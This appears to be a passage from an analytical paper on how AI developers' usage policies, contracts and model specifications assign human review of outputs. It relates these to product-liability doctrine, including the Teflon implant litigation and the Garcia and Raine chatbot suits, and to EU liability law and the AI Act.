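Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counts five versions of Anthropic's usage policy since September 2023. An early version required businesses to have a qualified professional review "any content" they provided to consumers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, required review only for advice, recommendations and subjective decisions that directly affect individuals in high-risk domains. It "strongly encouraged" review of other content.

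The clause in force from September 2025 was similar, according to the copy in *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*, a page from the terms-monitoring service ConductAtlas. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that the requirements applied to outputs that consumers see, not to dealings between businesses.

| | June 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
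| Uses listed | Seven broad categories | Seven broad categories | 11 areas with named acts, plus six kinds of physical action |
| Reviewer | Qualified professional in the field | Qualified professional in the field | Person with relevant training or experience, licensed if the law requires it |
| Authority to change the output | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in the review clause | Required |
| Automatically published media content | Listed as high-risk | Listed as high-risk | Not listed |

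The current version of Anthropic's rules covers more of a person's dealings with institutions. In June 2024, the housing category covered eligibility, including for leases and home loans. It now also covers ending a tenancy and starting an eviction. The employment category has expanded from hiring and similar decisions to include shifts, pay and discipline. Anthropic also now names public benefits and asylum decisions.

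The new list also omits some cases that the old one covered. A news site that automatically publishes a false accusation might breach Anthropic's ban on misleading information about a person, but the policy no longer requires an editor to check the article first. The June 2024 legal category included "decisions with legal implications", which could cover many disputes between a company and an individual. The current legal area covers advising individuals and preparing legal documents for them. Naming specific acts makes it easier for customers to tell whether the requirements apply to them, but leaves more uses outside the list.

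Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes annual revisions prompted by new model capabilities and customers' feedback. A new rule for a use that appears shortly after an update could therefore take a year. Between updates, Anthropic can add examples to its help page *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, which illustrates how existing rules apply.

Rijo notes that Anthropic can also now suspend a customer's access if it suspects a violation, whereas previously it had to learn of one. This probably helps more against prohibited uses than against customers who skip human review. Anthropic can examine the requests that reach its models, but it cannot tell whether anyone at a bank read a letter refusing a loan before posting it.

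### OpenAI's open-ended test

OpenAI prohibits the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The ban covers any decision, transaction, form submission or other step that would "materially affect" someone's safety, rights, access to essential services or similarly important interests. OpenAI lists 12 areas, including housing, employment, migration and product safety components, but introduces them with "such as", so an unlisted area can count.

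The previous wording, in OpenAI's *Usage policies* of October 2025, referred to "high-stakes decisions" and had no test of material effect. The change suits AI agents because someone can lose a benefit when an agent submits a form with the wrong date, even if the agent's user would not recognise anything it did as a decision.

OpenAI's rule is closer to what Kaplow calls a standard than Anthropic's list is, so it covers more uses but leaves more for the customer to judge. A customer that judges wrongly can appeal a penalty, and OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions to approved partners. But the policy gives ordinary customers no way to ask in advance whether an effect is material, a question that would naturally have come up when OpenAI still reviewed each application.

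OpenAI's policy contains much less about the review itself. It requires "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" in tools that give other people tailored advice that requires a licence. For other high-stakes actions, the policy apparently allows any human to do the review.

| Part of the instruction | Anthropic, recommendations | Anthropic, equipment | OpenAI, high-stakes actions |
|---|---|---|---|
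| Which cases | Named acts in 11 areas | Hardware that can injure people and acts without human approval | Steps that materially affect a person, in areas such as the 12 listed |
| Who reviews | Someone with relevant training or experience, licensed if the law requires it | A qualified individual | A human |
| What they see | Not specified | The equipment in operation | Not specified |
| What they may change or stop | The recommendation | The equipment, at any time | Not specified |
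| How much time | Not specified, but before delivery or action | Not specified | Not specified |

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also require people who use its agents to provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes giving clear instructions, setting limits, and reviewing the agent's actions and communications. This duty resembles the agenda-setting that Baum and colleagues propose, but the terms give no method for doing it.

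The same terms contain a more precise rule for ChatGPT for Healthcare. Clinicians must not use it to analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. Because the rule depends on the type of data, clinicians can follow it whatever they are trying to find out, and software could enforce much of it by rejecting those files. It is much harder to check whether clinicians follow the accompanying instruction to verify the product's information and not rely "primarily or solely" on it.

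### Google and the open-weight licences

The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy resembles OpenAI's. It bars automated decisions made without human supervision in high-risk domains if they have a "material detrimental impact on individual rights". Its examples of these domains are employment, healthcare, finance, law, housing, insurance and social welfare. A decision entirely in someone's favour is not "detrimental" and so falls outside the ban, which is rather like Anthropic's waiver. Google requires "supervision", which could mean less than a review of each case.

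Licences for open-weight models vary widely. Meta's licence for Llama 4 (2025) is fairly restrictive. Its acceptable use policy prohibits the unlicensed practice of a profession, the operation of heavy machinery or critical infrastructure, and discrimination or other unlawful or harmful conduct in providing housing, jobs or credit. It also requires users to disclose known dangers of their systems to end users. These rules mostly ban particular uses and results, and they don't include a general duty to have a person review consequential outputs.

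DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence. Anyone may use, modify or sell the model if they keep the copyright and permission notice, and the developer gives no warranty. The licence contains no instructions on oversight. DeepSeek's earlier model licence, which covered the first release of its V3 model, prohibited fully automated decisions that adversely affect a person's legal rights, but the company dropped that condition when it moved to the MIT licence.

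A deployer can easily be subject to several of these sets of rules at once. Databricks, a cloud company that gives customers access to many developers' models, lists the policies and licences that apply to them, including those for Claude, Llama and DeepSeek models. An integrator that switches to a cheaper model may no longer be contractually required to have someone review the outputs, even though the people affected and the possible harm are the same.

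### A landlord's repair requests

A private landlord might receive 200 repair requests a month from tenants and use a model to rank them by urgency. Contractors would then work down the list.

Anthropic's housing area covers applications to rent or buy, the ending of tenancies, evictions and foreclosures, but not a landlord's ranking of repairs. The area for public benefits mentions "essential services", but a private landlord's repairs probably don't belong there. The landlord therefore needs no qualified reviewer and doesn't have to tell tenants about the ranking. The older category of decisions with legal implications arguably did cover the ranking, because landlords often have a legal duty to make repairs.

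Other parts of Anthropic's policy apply to variants of the system. If the model marks down tenants it considers untrustworthy, and the landlord hasn't told them or obtained their consent, Anthropic prohibits the use. If tenants report faults to a chatbot, the landlord must disclose that it is an AI. If the model can also operate a boiler in ways that could injure someone, the equipment rules require a stop function and independent limits. The landlord has no comparable safety requirements to meet when the model decides that a broken boiler can wait three weeks for repair.

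OpenAI's policy covers more, including housing. A slow response to a gas leak plainly affects a tenant's safety, while a squeaky door doesn't materially affect anyone. But the landlord can't tell which requests are serious until somebody reads them, and the landlord bought the system to avoid that reading. The safest interpretation is that a person must review the whole ranking. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) was simpler, since it barred users from making automated housing decisions without human involvement, whatever the stakes. OpenAI also bans classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits. A ranking that penalised tenants for complaining often would probably breach that ban even if a person reviewed it.

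Suppose the landlord uses an OpenAI model and assigns a member of staff to review the list. The obvious method is to check the top 20 requests before contractors set out. Ten requests are urgent this month. The model has put nine of them in the top 20 but has placed the tenth, which mentions "a funny smell near the cooker", at number 140, where the reviewer will not see it. In the earlier formula, *t* is zero for this kind of error.

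The reviewer could add a random sample of the other 180 requests. A sample of 20 would include the gas leak about 11% of the time, and the reviewer would have to read 171 of the 180 to have a 95% chance of finding it. At a minute each, reading all 200 requests takes three hours and 20 minutes a month, which a landlord of this size could probably manage. An organisation with 20,000 requests would need about 333 hours, and might prefer to search for words such as "gas", "smell" and "sparks" and read every match.

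The landlord wouldn't learn any of this from either main policy. Nor would the landlord learn whether a minute is enough time for a review, or that the reviewer should see the tenant's own words and photographs because a summary might leave out the smell. Choosing the reviewer is also difficult, because a letting agent may know the building well but not know that a yellow flame on a gas boiler can be a sign of carbon monoxide.

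Developers could give some of the missing advice without knowing about landlords. A developer could write, "If you use the model to rank cases and people act only on the top of the list, check the cases near the bottom, because nobody else will notice an error there." This would also apply to hospital referrals, complaints to a bank and reports of child neglect. The developer could add a table of sample sizes. The deployer would still have to decide how many missed cases are tolerable, but a small landlord would no longer have to discover the sampling problem alone.

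### What the contracts leave with the customer

Developers make their usage policies binding by writing them into contracts. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) include its usage policy, so the policy would bind a landlord with a personal account. An early version of Anthropic's commercial terms bound businesses to the policy and allowed Anthropic to update it. Terms adapted for resale to the US government bind both the customer and its users. The policy also covers end users of products that integrate Claude, some of whom may not know they are using a Claude model.

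The contracts also assign responsibility for bad outputs. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older contract for business customers, make the customer solely responsible for evaluating outputs for accuracy and appropriateness, "including by utilizing human review as appropriate". OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, but otherwise supplies them "as is" and doesn't promise that their content will be accurate.

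OpenAI's terms cap each side's liability to the other at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with some exceptions. One exception is the duty to indemnify, or cover the other side's costs when a third party makes a claim. OpenAI indemnifies the customer for intellectual property claims, and the customer indemnifies OpenAI for claims related to the applications the customer builds. If a software company pays OpenAI $500 a month for the model behind the landlord's ranking, it could generally recover at most $6,000 from OpenAI for losses from a wrong ranking. If an injured tenant sued OpenAI over the same product, the software company could owe OpenAI far more than $6,000.

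These terms were once typical of the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) compared the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI, and found that all five supplied their services "as is", disclaimed warranties and excluded most types of damages. The institute was arguing for EU obligations on developers, and some of the contracts have since changed.

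Contract theory offers a reasonable case for leaving review to the customer, but only if the customer can find out what it needs to know. To decide how much review is "appropriate", the customer needs to know how often the model makes errors of the relevant kind, and these terms don't require the developer to measure that for the customer's use. They also give the developer little financial reason to help, because the customer bears most of the consequences of a poor decision.

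### Instructions built into software

Some oversight instructions are written for programmers. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard, introduced by Anthropic in November 2024, that lets AI applications use outside tools and data. The model generates a request to use a tool, for example to send an email or change a database record, and the application passes the request to the tool. The 2025 versions of the specification state that there should always be "a human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations".

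The accompanying guidance covers what the reviewer sees, which the usage policies leave out. Applications should show which tools the model can use, indicate when it uses one, display the inputs before sending them, and ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. Because a tool call triggers this guidance, it applies to any use, listed or not.

The rule is weaker than it sounds, however. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation that a programmer may set aside for good reason, while "must" marks a requirement. The specification also acknowledges that the protocol itself can't enforce its security principles. Nor is it entirely clear what counts as an ability to deny. An application that sends every request automatically after three seconds, with a "cancel" button on the screen, arguably gives the user that ability.

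A tool call is also an imperfect sign of danger. The landlord's model can rank a gas leak 140th in a list without calling any tool. If the landlord gives it tools to email the tenant, book a contractor and update the records, 200 requests a month could produce 600 approval prompts, most of them for harmless actions. Tools can be labeled read-only or destructive, which would let an application ask less often. But whoever supplies the tool writes the label, and under the specification, applications should not trust labels from untrusted sources.

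Anthropic requires developers who want a tool listed in its directory to document the tool's intended purpose, provide at least three working examples and supply a test account with sample data. The person setting up a system could use these to see what the tool does before letting a model call it.

### Instructions addressed to the model

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. These documents matter for unforeseen uses because the trained behaviour is present wherever the model is used, even by customers who have never read a usage policy.

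OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* sets out five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A model should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people want, within firm boundaries and subject to human oversight. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It is trying to give a model something like the background knowledge that leads a human worker to walk around a vase without being told to.

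Anthropic trains its general-access models using its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. The constitution explains the reasons for most of the behaviour it describes and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritise safety, which here means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI, mainly people's ability to correct or stop an AI system whose values may be flawed. A model could fully respect this oversight and still misjudge a repair request.

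In the constitution, Anthropic also says that Claude should avoid needless interruptions during long tasks, for example by making its choices clear and reversible, but should take special care before potentially destructive actions. Anthropic says the moment before such an action is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. This trigger for review does not require a list of uses, but it depends on the model recognising that an action is destructive. The model may fail to do so if nobody has told it the facts about the setting that make the action dangerous.

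Anthropic replaced a list of principles for its models with explanations, but ten months later it gave its customers a longer and more specific list of rules. A list makes some sense for customers, who want to know whether they have broken a contract, because an explanation of values won't settle that. But customers, like models, meet cases that no list covers, so a developer could also give them its reasons for requiring review.

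Both documents are evidence of what the companies intend, but training may not fully produce it. Customers can also unintentionally weaken the effect. If a tenant's repair request mentions a funny smell near the cooker, a well-trained model might warn that the tenant should call the gas emergency line now, even though the developer never considered repair requests. But if the integrator's system prompt tells the model to return only a ranked list of request numbers, the model can't include the warning without breaking that instruction.

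## Product-safety law on intended use and foreseeable misuse

Makers of drugs and machine tools told customers not to use their products in certain ways long before AI companies published usage policies. Courts have often had to decide how much such an instruction protects the maker when someone ignores it and gets hurt. It helps the maker but rarely settles the case. Product law also has doctrines for companies that sell parts and materials without knowing what their customers will make from them. These doctrines are probably the closest legal precedent for a company that sells access to a general-purpose model.

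### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

A product's intended use is the one its maker describes in the instructions, marketing and documentation (EU law calls this the "intended purpose"). Makers must also plan for some uses they didn't intend. ISO 12100, the international standard for designing safe machinery, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the designer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. For example, a machine's designer should expect some workers to reach past a guard to clear a jam.

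A manufacturer's duty to design for misuse has limits. For example, under the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), a manufacturer doesn't have to design a chair for a student who climbs onto the top bar of the chair's back to reach a bookshelf. The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and academics, summarises US case law in its Restatements. They aren't legislation, but many courts follow them.

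Foreseeability generally concerns the kind of use, so a maker isn't excused just because it never imagined a particular customer. An AI developer can foresee that customers will rank people by urgency and deal with those at the top first, even if it never thought of a landlord ranking repair requests. A use can therefore be legally foreseeable even if no developer has listed it. So can a use that customers conceal, since a company that prohibits something presumably expects some customers to try it.

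### When a warning is not enough

Section 2 of the Restatement recognises three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks, and a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have done so. In both cases, the omission must also make the product "not reasonably safe". The duty to warn doesn't normally extend to obvious dangers.

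The Restatement's commentary says that a maker who can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so, rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. People may never see the warning, may not be paying attention, or may have little reason to follow it.

The Supreme Court of Texas adopted this reasoning in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic fitted a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim, and the tyre exploded and injured him. A prominent label on the tyre warned against this and showed a worker thrown into the air. The manufacturer still lost because the jury had evidence that competitors already used a safer design for the tyre's inner edge.

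An example with invented numbers shows why courts compare warnings with redesigns. Suppose a company sells 100,000 machines, and without any precaution 100 of them would injure someone. A warning that 80% of users obey leaves 20 injuries. A redesign that removes the hazard costs £2 a machine, or £200,000 in total, which is £10,000 for each of those 20 injuries prevented. That seems reasonable if the injury is a crushed hand, but perhaps not if it is a bruise.

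Under ISO 12100, designers reduce risk in a fixed order. They first remove hazards through the design itself, then guard against those that remain, and only then tell users about the risk that is left. An oversight instruction in a usage policy belongs to the last step, however strict its wording. The independent speed limits that Anthropic requires on equipment belong to an earlier step. Software for case notes could also have a guard, such as a control that stops staff from filing a summary until they have opened the recording. If a developer could easily make its model mark every statement that has no basis in the recording, an instruction to "check every statement" would be a poor substitute.

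### Makers who cannot know the end use

The component-parts doctrine limits the liability of a company whose part or material goes into someone else's product. Under section 5 of the Restatement, the supplier is liable for harm caused by the finished product only if a defect in the component caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design and the integration created a defect that caused the harm. Otherwise the company that designed the finished product is responsible, because it chose the component and knows what it is for.

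Under the bulk-supplier and sophisticated-user doctrines, a supplier may be able to rely on its customer to warn the people who use the product, particularly if the customer already understands the danger. For example, a chemical company that delivers a solvent by tanker has no package on which to print a warning for its customer's workers. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the Supreme Court of California held that the supplier must have warned the buyer, or known that the buyer was or should have been aware of the specific danger. The supplier must also have actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to pass the warning on. The defendant had brokered asbestos for Johns-Manville, which knew a great deal about asbestos, but it lost because it had not established that reliance.

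A test that depends on the customer's sophistication would be awkward for an AI developer with thousands of customers on standard terms, because the developer may not know which of them are sophisticated. A hospital group with its own evaluation team may well be, but a charity that writes 40 summaries a month probably isn't. A clause that makes the customer responsible for human review records what the customer agreed to do, but doesn't make it reasonable to expect that the customer can do it.

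Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug generally meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. The doctor understands the warning, knows the patient's history and controls access to the drug. This is the doctrine most like human review, since it places a qualified person between the product and the individual at risk. It assumes that doctors take account of the warnings, but courts mostly don't test whether they do.

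The rule that drug makers need only warn health professionals has exceptions. The Restatement requires a direct warning to patients if the maker has reason to know that health professionals won't be in a position to reduce the risk, as in some mass vaccination programmes. In *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), the Supreme Court of New Jersey refused to apply the rule to a contraceptive that its maker had advertised directly to women. By the same reasoning, a developer that promotes a chatbot to the public would find it hard to argue that warning professionals was enough.

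### Teflon in jaw implants

In the late 1960s Charles Homsy, a researcher at Methodist Hospital in Houston, invented Proplast, a spongy implant material made partly from DuPont's Teflon. He founded a company, Vitek, to sell it. One of Vitek's products replaced the cushioning part of the temporomandibular joint, where the lower jaw meets the skull. Vitek moulded Proplast into shape and covered one side with a smooth Teflon film, which was supposed to protect it from wear.

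DuPont had warned about this kind of use from the start, according to Judge Bowman's opinion for the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit in *In re TMJ Implants* (1996). In March 1967 DuPont wrote to the hospital that it did not make Teflon for medical applications and had not done the long-term studies that such uses needed. It cited published reports that pure Teflon implants wore badly and tended to disintegrate in load-bearing joints. DuPont required the hospital to sign a disclaimer agreeing to rely on its own medical and legal judgement. Homsy replied that DuPont's account of the research was "crucially incomplete" and that later work had solved the problems. DuPont agreed to supply the material.

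In 1977 DuPont told Vitek in a policy statement that it made Teflon resins "for industrial purposes only", sold no medical grades, and expected anyone who used the resins in medicine to accept full responsibility. Homsy signed the statement and also agreed to follow the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, and to run any human trials lawfully. Two FDA advisory committees concluded that long-term trials had shown Proplast to be safe and effective, and in 1983 the FDA authorised the sale of the jaw implants.

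By the late 1980s it was clear that the film was breaking into particles. The particles irritated patients' tissue, the surrounding bone wore away, and many patients needed further operations. DuPont stopped supplying Vitek in November 1989, and in January 1991 the FDA ordered the implants off the market. Vitek went bankrupt, which left patients with little hope of compensation from the implant's designer. Many sued DuPont instead, and the federal courts consolidated about 280 cases in Minnesota.

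Each implant contained a few cents' worth of Teflon and sold for at least $50. The district court ruled for DuPont without a trial, and the Eighth Circuit affirmed. Bowman reasoned that the film was safe for many uses, from pipe insulation to solar collectors, so the defect lay in Vitek's choice to use it in a jaw, and that a different design would have made it a different material. The court also held that DuPont had no duty to warn the patients. They argued that DuPont could have foreseen the use, but the court considered this irrelevant, because a supplier that had to act on foreseeable dangers would need an expert in every customer's business.

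The Eighth Circuit based its decision on the nature of the material and on DuPont's lack of control over the implant's design, neither of which depended on DuPont's disclaimers. The district court had also held, as an alternative ground, that DuPont had met any duty to warn by making sure Vitek understood the risk, but the Eighth Circuit did not need that ground.

Heaney, one of the three judges in *Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implant Recipients v. E.I. Du Pont De Nemours*, dissented. He objected to protecting suppliers who knew how a customer would use their product and that this use was gravely dangerous. The doctrine rests on the idea that a supplier usually doesn't know such things. A jury could have found that DuPont knew its film would go into jaws and would fragment there however Vitek designed the implant. A chemist who had worked at DuPont for more than 30 years had testified that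 Teflon breaks up severely under constant pressure from sharp edges. Heaney would have let a jury decide what DuPont knew and whether it should have warned Vitek adequately or refused to sell.

The dissent seems right about what would have protected patients. DuPont's texts were good by the standards of most AI usage policies. They described a specific failure, admitted that the evidence was missing and named the studies a buyer should do first. The buyer signed them, did studies and obtained the regulator's approval, but the implants still failed. A more effective measure was to stop selling, which DuPont did 22 years after its first letter, when lawsuits had begun.

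Other courts mostly agreed with the majority, and Bowman later noted in an opinion the "consistent success" of DuPont and Dow Chemical in jaw-implant cases. But winning was expensive, and in the early 1990s DuPont and some other suppliers restricted or ended sales of materials for permanent implants, including polyester that manufacturers used in artificial blood vessels. These sales were a tiny part of their business and not worth the legal costs.

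Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998 in response to a shortage of implant materials. The Act lets suppliers of implant materials and parts leave a lawsuit early unless they also made or sold the implant, or supplied something that didn't meet the agreed specifications. After a judgment, a court can bring a supplier back if the supplier's negligence or deliberate wrongdoing caused the harm. The Act was a reasonable response, though it left patients in a difficult position if the implant's manufacturer had no money.

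AI developers could make a similar case for protection, but a weaker one. DuPont lost very little by leaving the implant market, whereas AI developers seek customers in medicine, law and finance, so they have much more to lose by leaving.

### How far a model resembles Teflon

The argument about expertise applies well to AI, because an integrator usually knows more about the finished product than the upstream developer. If a landlord's software shows contractors only the top 20 repair requests, whoever designed the software chose to hide the rest.

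The argument that the material is safe in itself applies poorly to AI models. Teflon film had stable, well-documented properties and caused harm only when used in the wrong place. When a model adds a false report of suicidal ideation to a case note, the error comes from the model itself. A court might call that a component defect, although it would have no agreed specification to judge the model by. The argument that a different design "would not have been Teflon" is also less convincing for a model, because a developer can retrain it or add a safeguard and still sell a general-purpose model.

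DuPont told medical customers that its product was for industry, whereas OpenAI sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare. According to Bowman, a supplier may be strictly liable if its part was "specially designed for a particular use" or if it had some control over the final product's design. A developer that adapts a model for hospitals would therefore find it harder to claim the protection given to DuPont, even if the same model is also used to write advertising copy.

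DuPont also could not observe its Teflon once it was implanted in a patient's jaw. A developer that runs its model on its own servers processes every request and can block some of them or withdraw the service, though customers may have good reasons to limit how much of their data it keeps. Open-weight models are the nearest equivalent to Teflon because others can run them without sending requests to the developer.

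### Garcia: Google as an alleged component supplier

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose characters imitate fictional and real people. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed nearly all the claims to proceed, assuming, as courts do at that stage, that her factual allegations were true.

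The founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational model. According to the complaint, Google declined to release LaMDA in 2021 because of the company's safety and fairness policies. Garcia alleged that the model behind the app originated at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to its design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing infrastructure. The court held that Google would not be a component supplier merely because the app used technology similar to what Google had published. The claim could continue, however, because Google allegedly contributed technology and was closely involved in integrating it. The court contrasted this with an earlier case in which a manufacturer had designed car seats with a carmaker but had not substantially participated in integrating them.

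Garcia also claimed that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance with it. Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's text, and the court found that allegations of this kind could support an inference of actual knowledge. Routine services that anyone can buy don't count as substantial assistance, but Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies. The kind of knowledge that Heaney thought should matter in the Teflon case can therefore matter in an aiding-and-abetting claim.

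A developer that sells everyone the same access on standard terms is more like DuPont, while one that helps a customer build its product is more like Google as Garcia described it. This distinction could discourage developers from helping integrators with oversight, though probably less than it seems, because under the Restatement's commentary, technical advice about a component is not by itself substantial participation. Supplying software for testing reviewers with planted errors would therefore not, by itself, make a developer responsible for the whole product.

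The court also had to decide whether an app is a product, a question on which US courts are split. It treated Character.AI as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas the characters expressed. This distinction could be hard to apply to human review. If a summary of a recording contains a false sentence and the screen hides the recording from the reviewer, the sentence looks like content and the screen looks like design, but the two may cause the harm together.

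No court decided whether Google had supplied a component. Google told Law360 that it did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). In January 2026 the parties agreed to a settlement that covered Google and the founders as well as Character.AI, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. Other judges may find the 2025 ruling persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

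### Raine: breach of usage terms as a defence

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including strict liability for defective design and failure to warn. OpenAI both trains the model and runs the chatbot, so doctrines that protect component suppliers give it little help. No professional stood between the product and the user.

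OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death and cited its terms, which prohibit using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm. In its response, the company attributed the harm at least partly to Raine's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" (quoted in PC Gamer, *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told reporters that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

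Defendants often plead every available defence at once, so the list doesn't show which one OpenAI will rely on at trial. "Unforeseeable use" looks the weakest, because a company that writes a rule against using its chatbot for self-harm has evidently foreseen that someone might. The rule may still help OpenAI, since California courts can reduce damages in proportion to a user's fault, even in strict liability cases. But a jury may not assign much fault to a 16-year-old in distress.

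OpenAI's ability to monitor use counts against it here, as it never could against DuPont. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had technology to block conversations and used it on people seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use it for self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Both claims could be true, because a user may state one danger openly and conceal another. A duty to act on what the developer can see would therefore cover only the dangers that users reveal.

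The court has not ruled on the misuse defence in Raine. A San Francisco judge coordinated the case with 12 others in January 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By 1 December, 33 coordinated suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). OpenAI argues that strict product liability doesn't apply because ChatGPT is a service.

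That argument might expose OpenAI to a different standard. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Illinois over a person's "unsupervised use" of ChatGPT to conduct their own litigation. *Built to Blame*, an analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, explains that Nippon Life treats OpenAI as a service provider with professional responsibilities and accuses it of practising law without a licence. OpenAI's usage policy requires a licensed professional to be involved in tailored legal advice, but a person who asks ChatGPT directly may not have one.

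### The EU's new directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, classifies software as a product, including AI systems, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. This avoids the American argument over whether software is a product or a service. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for defects the software causes.

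A component can be intangible, so a model inside another company's application can count as one. The component's maker is liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the component was defective, made the product defective and was integrated under the product maker's control. The component's maker has a defence if the defect is due to the finished product's design. This rule resembles the American one, and it will probably raise the same difficulty of separating a model's errors from an integrator's choices.

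Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use, among other things. The directive's recitals, which explain its provisions, extend foreseeable use to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine user losing concentration. A reviewer who approves the two-hundredth draft of the day without reading it seems much like that machine user. The recitals add that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a maker cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A developer that publishes a long list of possible errors and tells customers to check everything would therefore gain limited protection.

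Under the directive, makers who keep control of a product after selling it can also be liable for defects that arise later from their updates or from a failure to supply updates needed for safety. This rule suits models that developers host and revise. Contracts cannot limit liability to the injured person. OpenAI's cap on damages may still bind the software company that buys access to a model, but it would not bind a tenant poisoned by carbon monoxide after that company's product ranked a faulty boiler as a minor repair. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively hard to prove, a court can presume the defect once the claimant shows it is likely.

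The law is less clear when the harm comes from a model's words. The recitals say that information is not a product. In *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), decided under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing dangerous health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. Courts have yet to settle whether a chatbot that gave the same advice would count as defective software or as a source of wrong information.

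Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, but not for purely financial loss or discrimination alone. A person who loses a job, a loan or a benefit because a reviewer approved a wrong recommendation would usually have to claim under a different law, even though employment, credit and public benefits are among the areas where Anthropic requires human review.

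## AI legislation on developers' instructions

A rejected job applicant can claim little under the EU's new liability directive, but the EU's AI Act is meant to prevent wrong decisions in recruitment and other areas. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and sets heavy requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including that they come with instructions for human oversight. If a system is built on a general-purpose model, the integrator usually has to write these instructions, and it may know little about how the model fails.

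### How the Act divides the work

A system is high-risk if it is a product that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment and credit. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example.

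Suppose a software company builds a CV-sorting tool on another company's general-purpose model and sells it to employers. The Act calls the software company the "provider" of the tool. The work then proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Under Article 9, the integrator identifies the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when employers use the tool as intended and when they misuse it in foreseeable ways.
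2. It removes or reduces those risks through design as far as technically feasible, adds controls for the risks that remain, and gives employers information and perhaps training. It also tests the tool against thresholds it has set beforehand.
3. Under Article 14, it decides how people will oversee the tool. It can build the measures into the software, identify measures for the employer to carry out, or do both.
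4. Under Article 13, it describes these measures in the instructions for use, along with the tool's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy.
5. Under Article 26, the employer follows the instructions and assigns the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that following the instructions creates a risk, it must suspend use and inform the integrator or distributor and the authorities.

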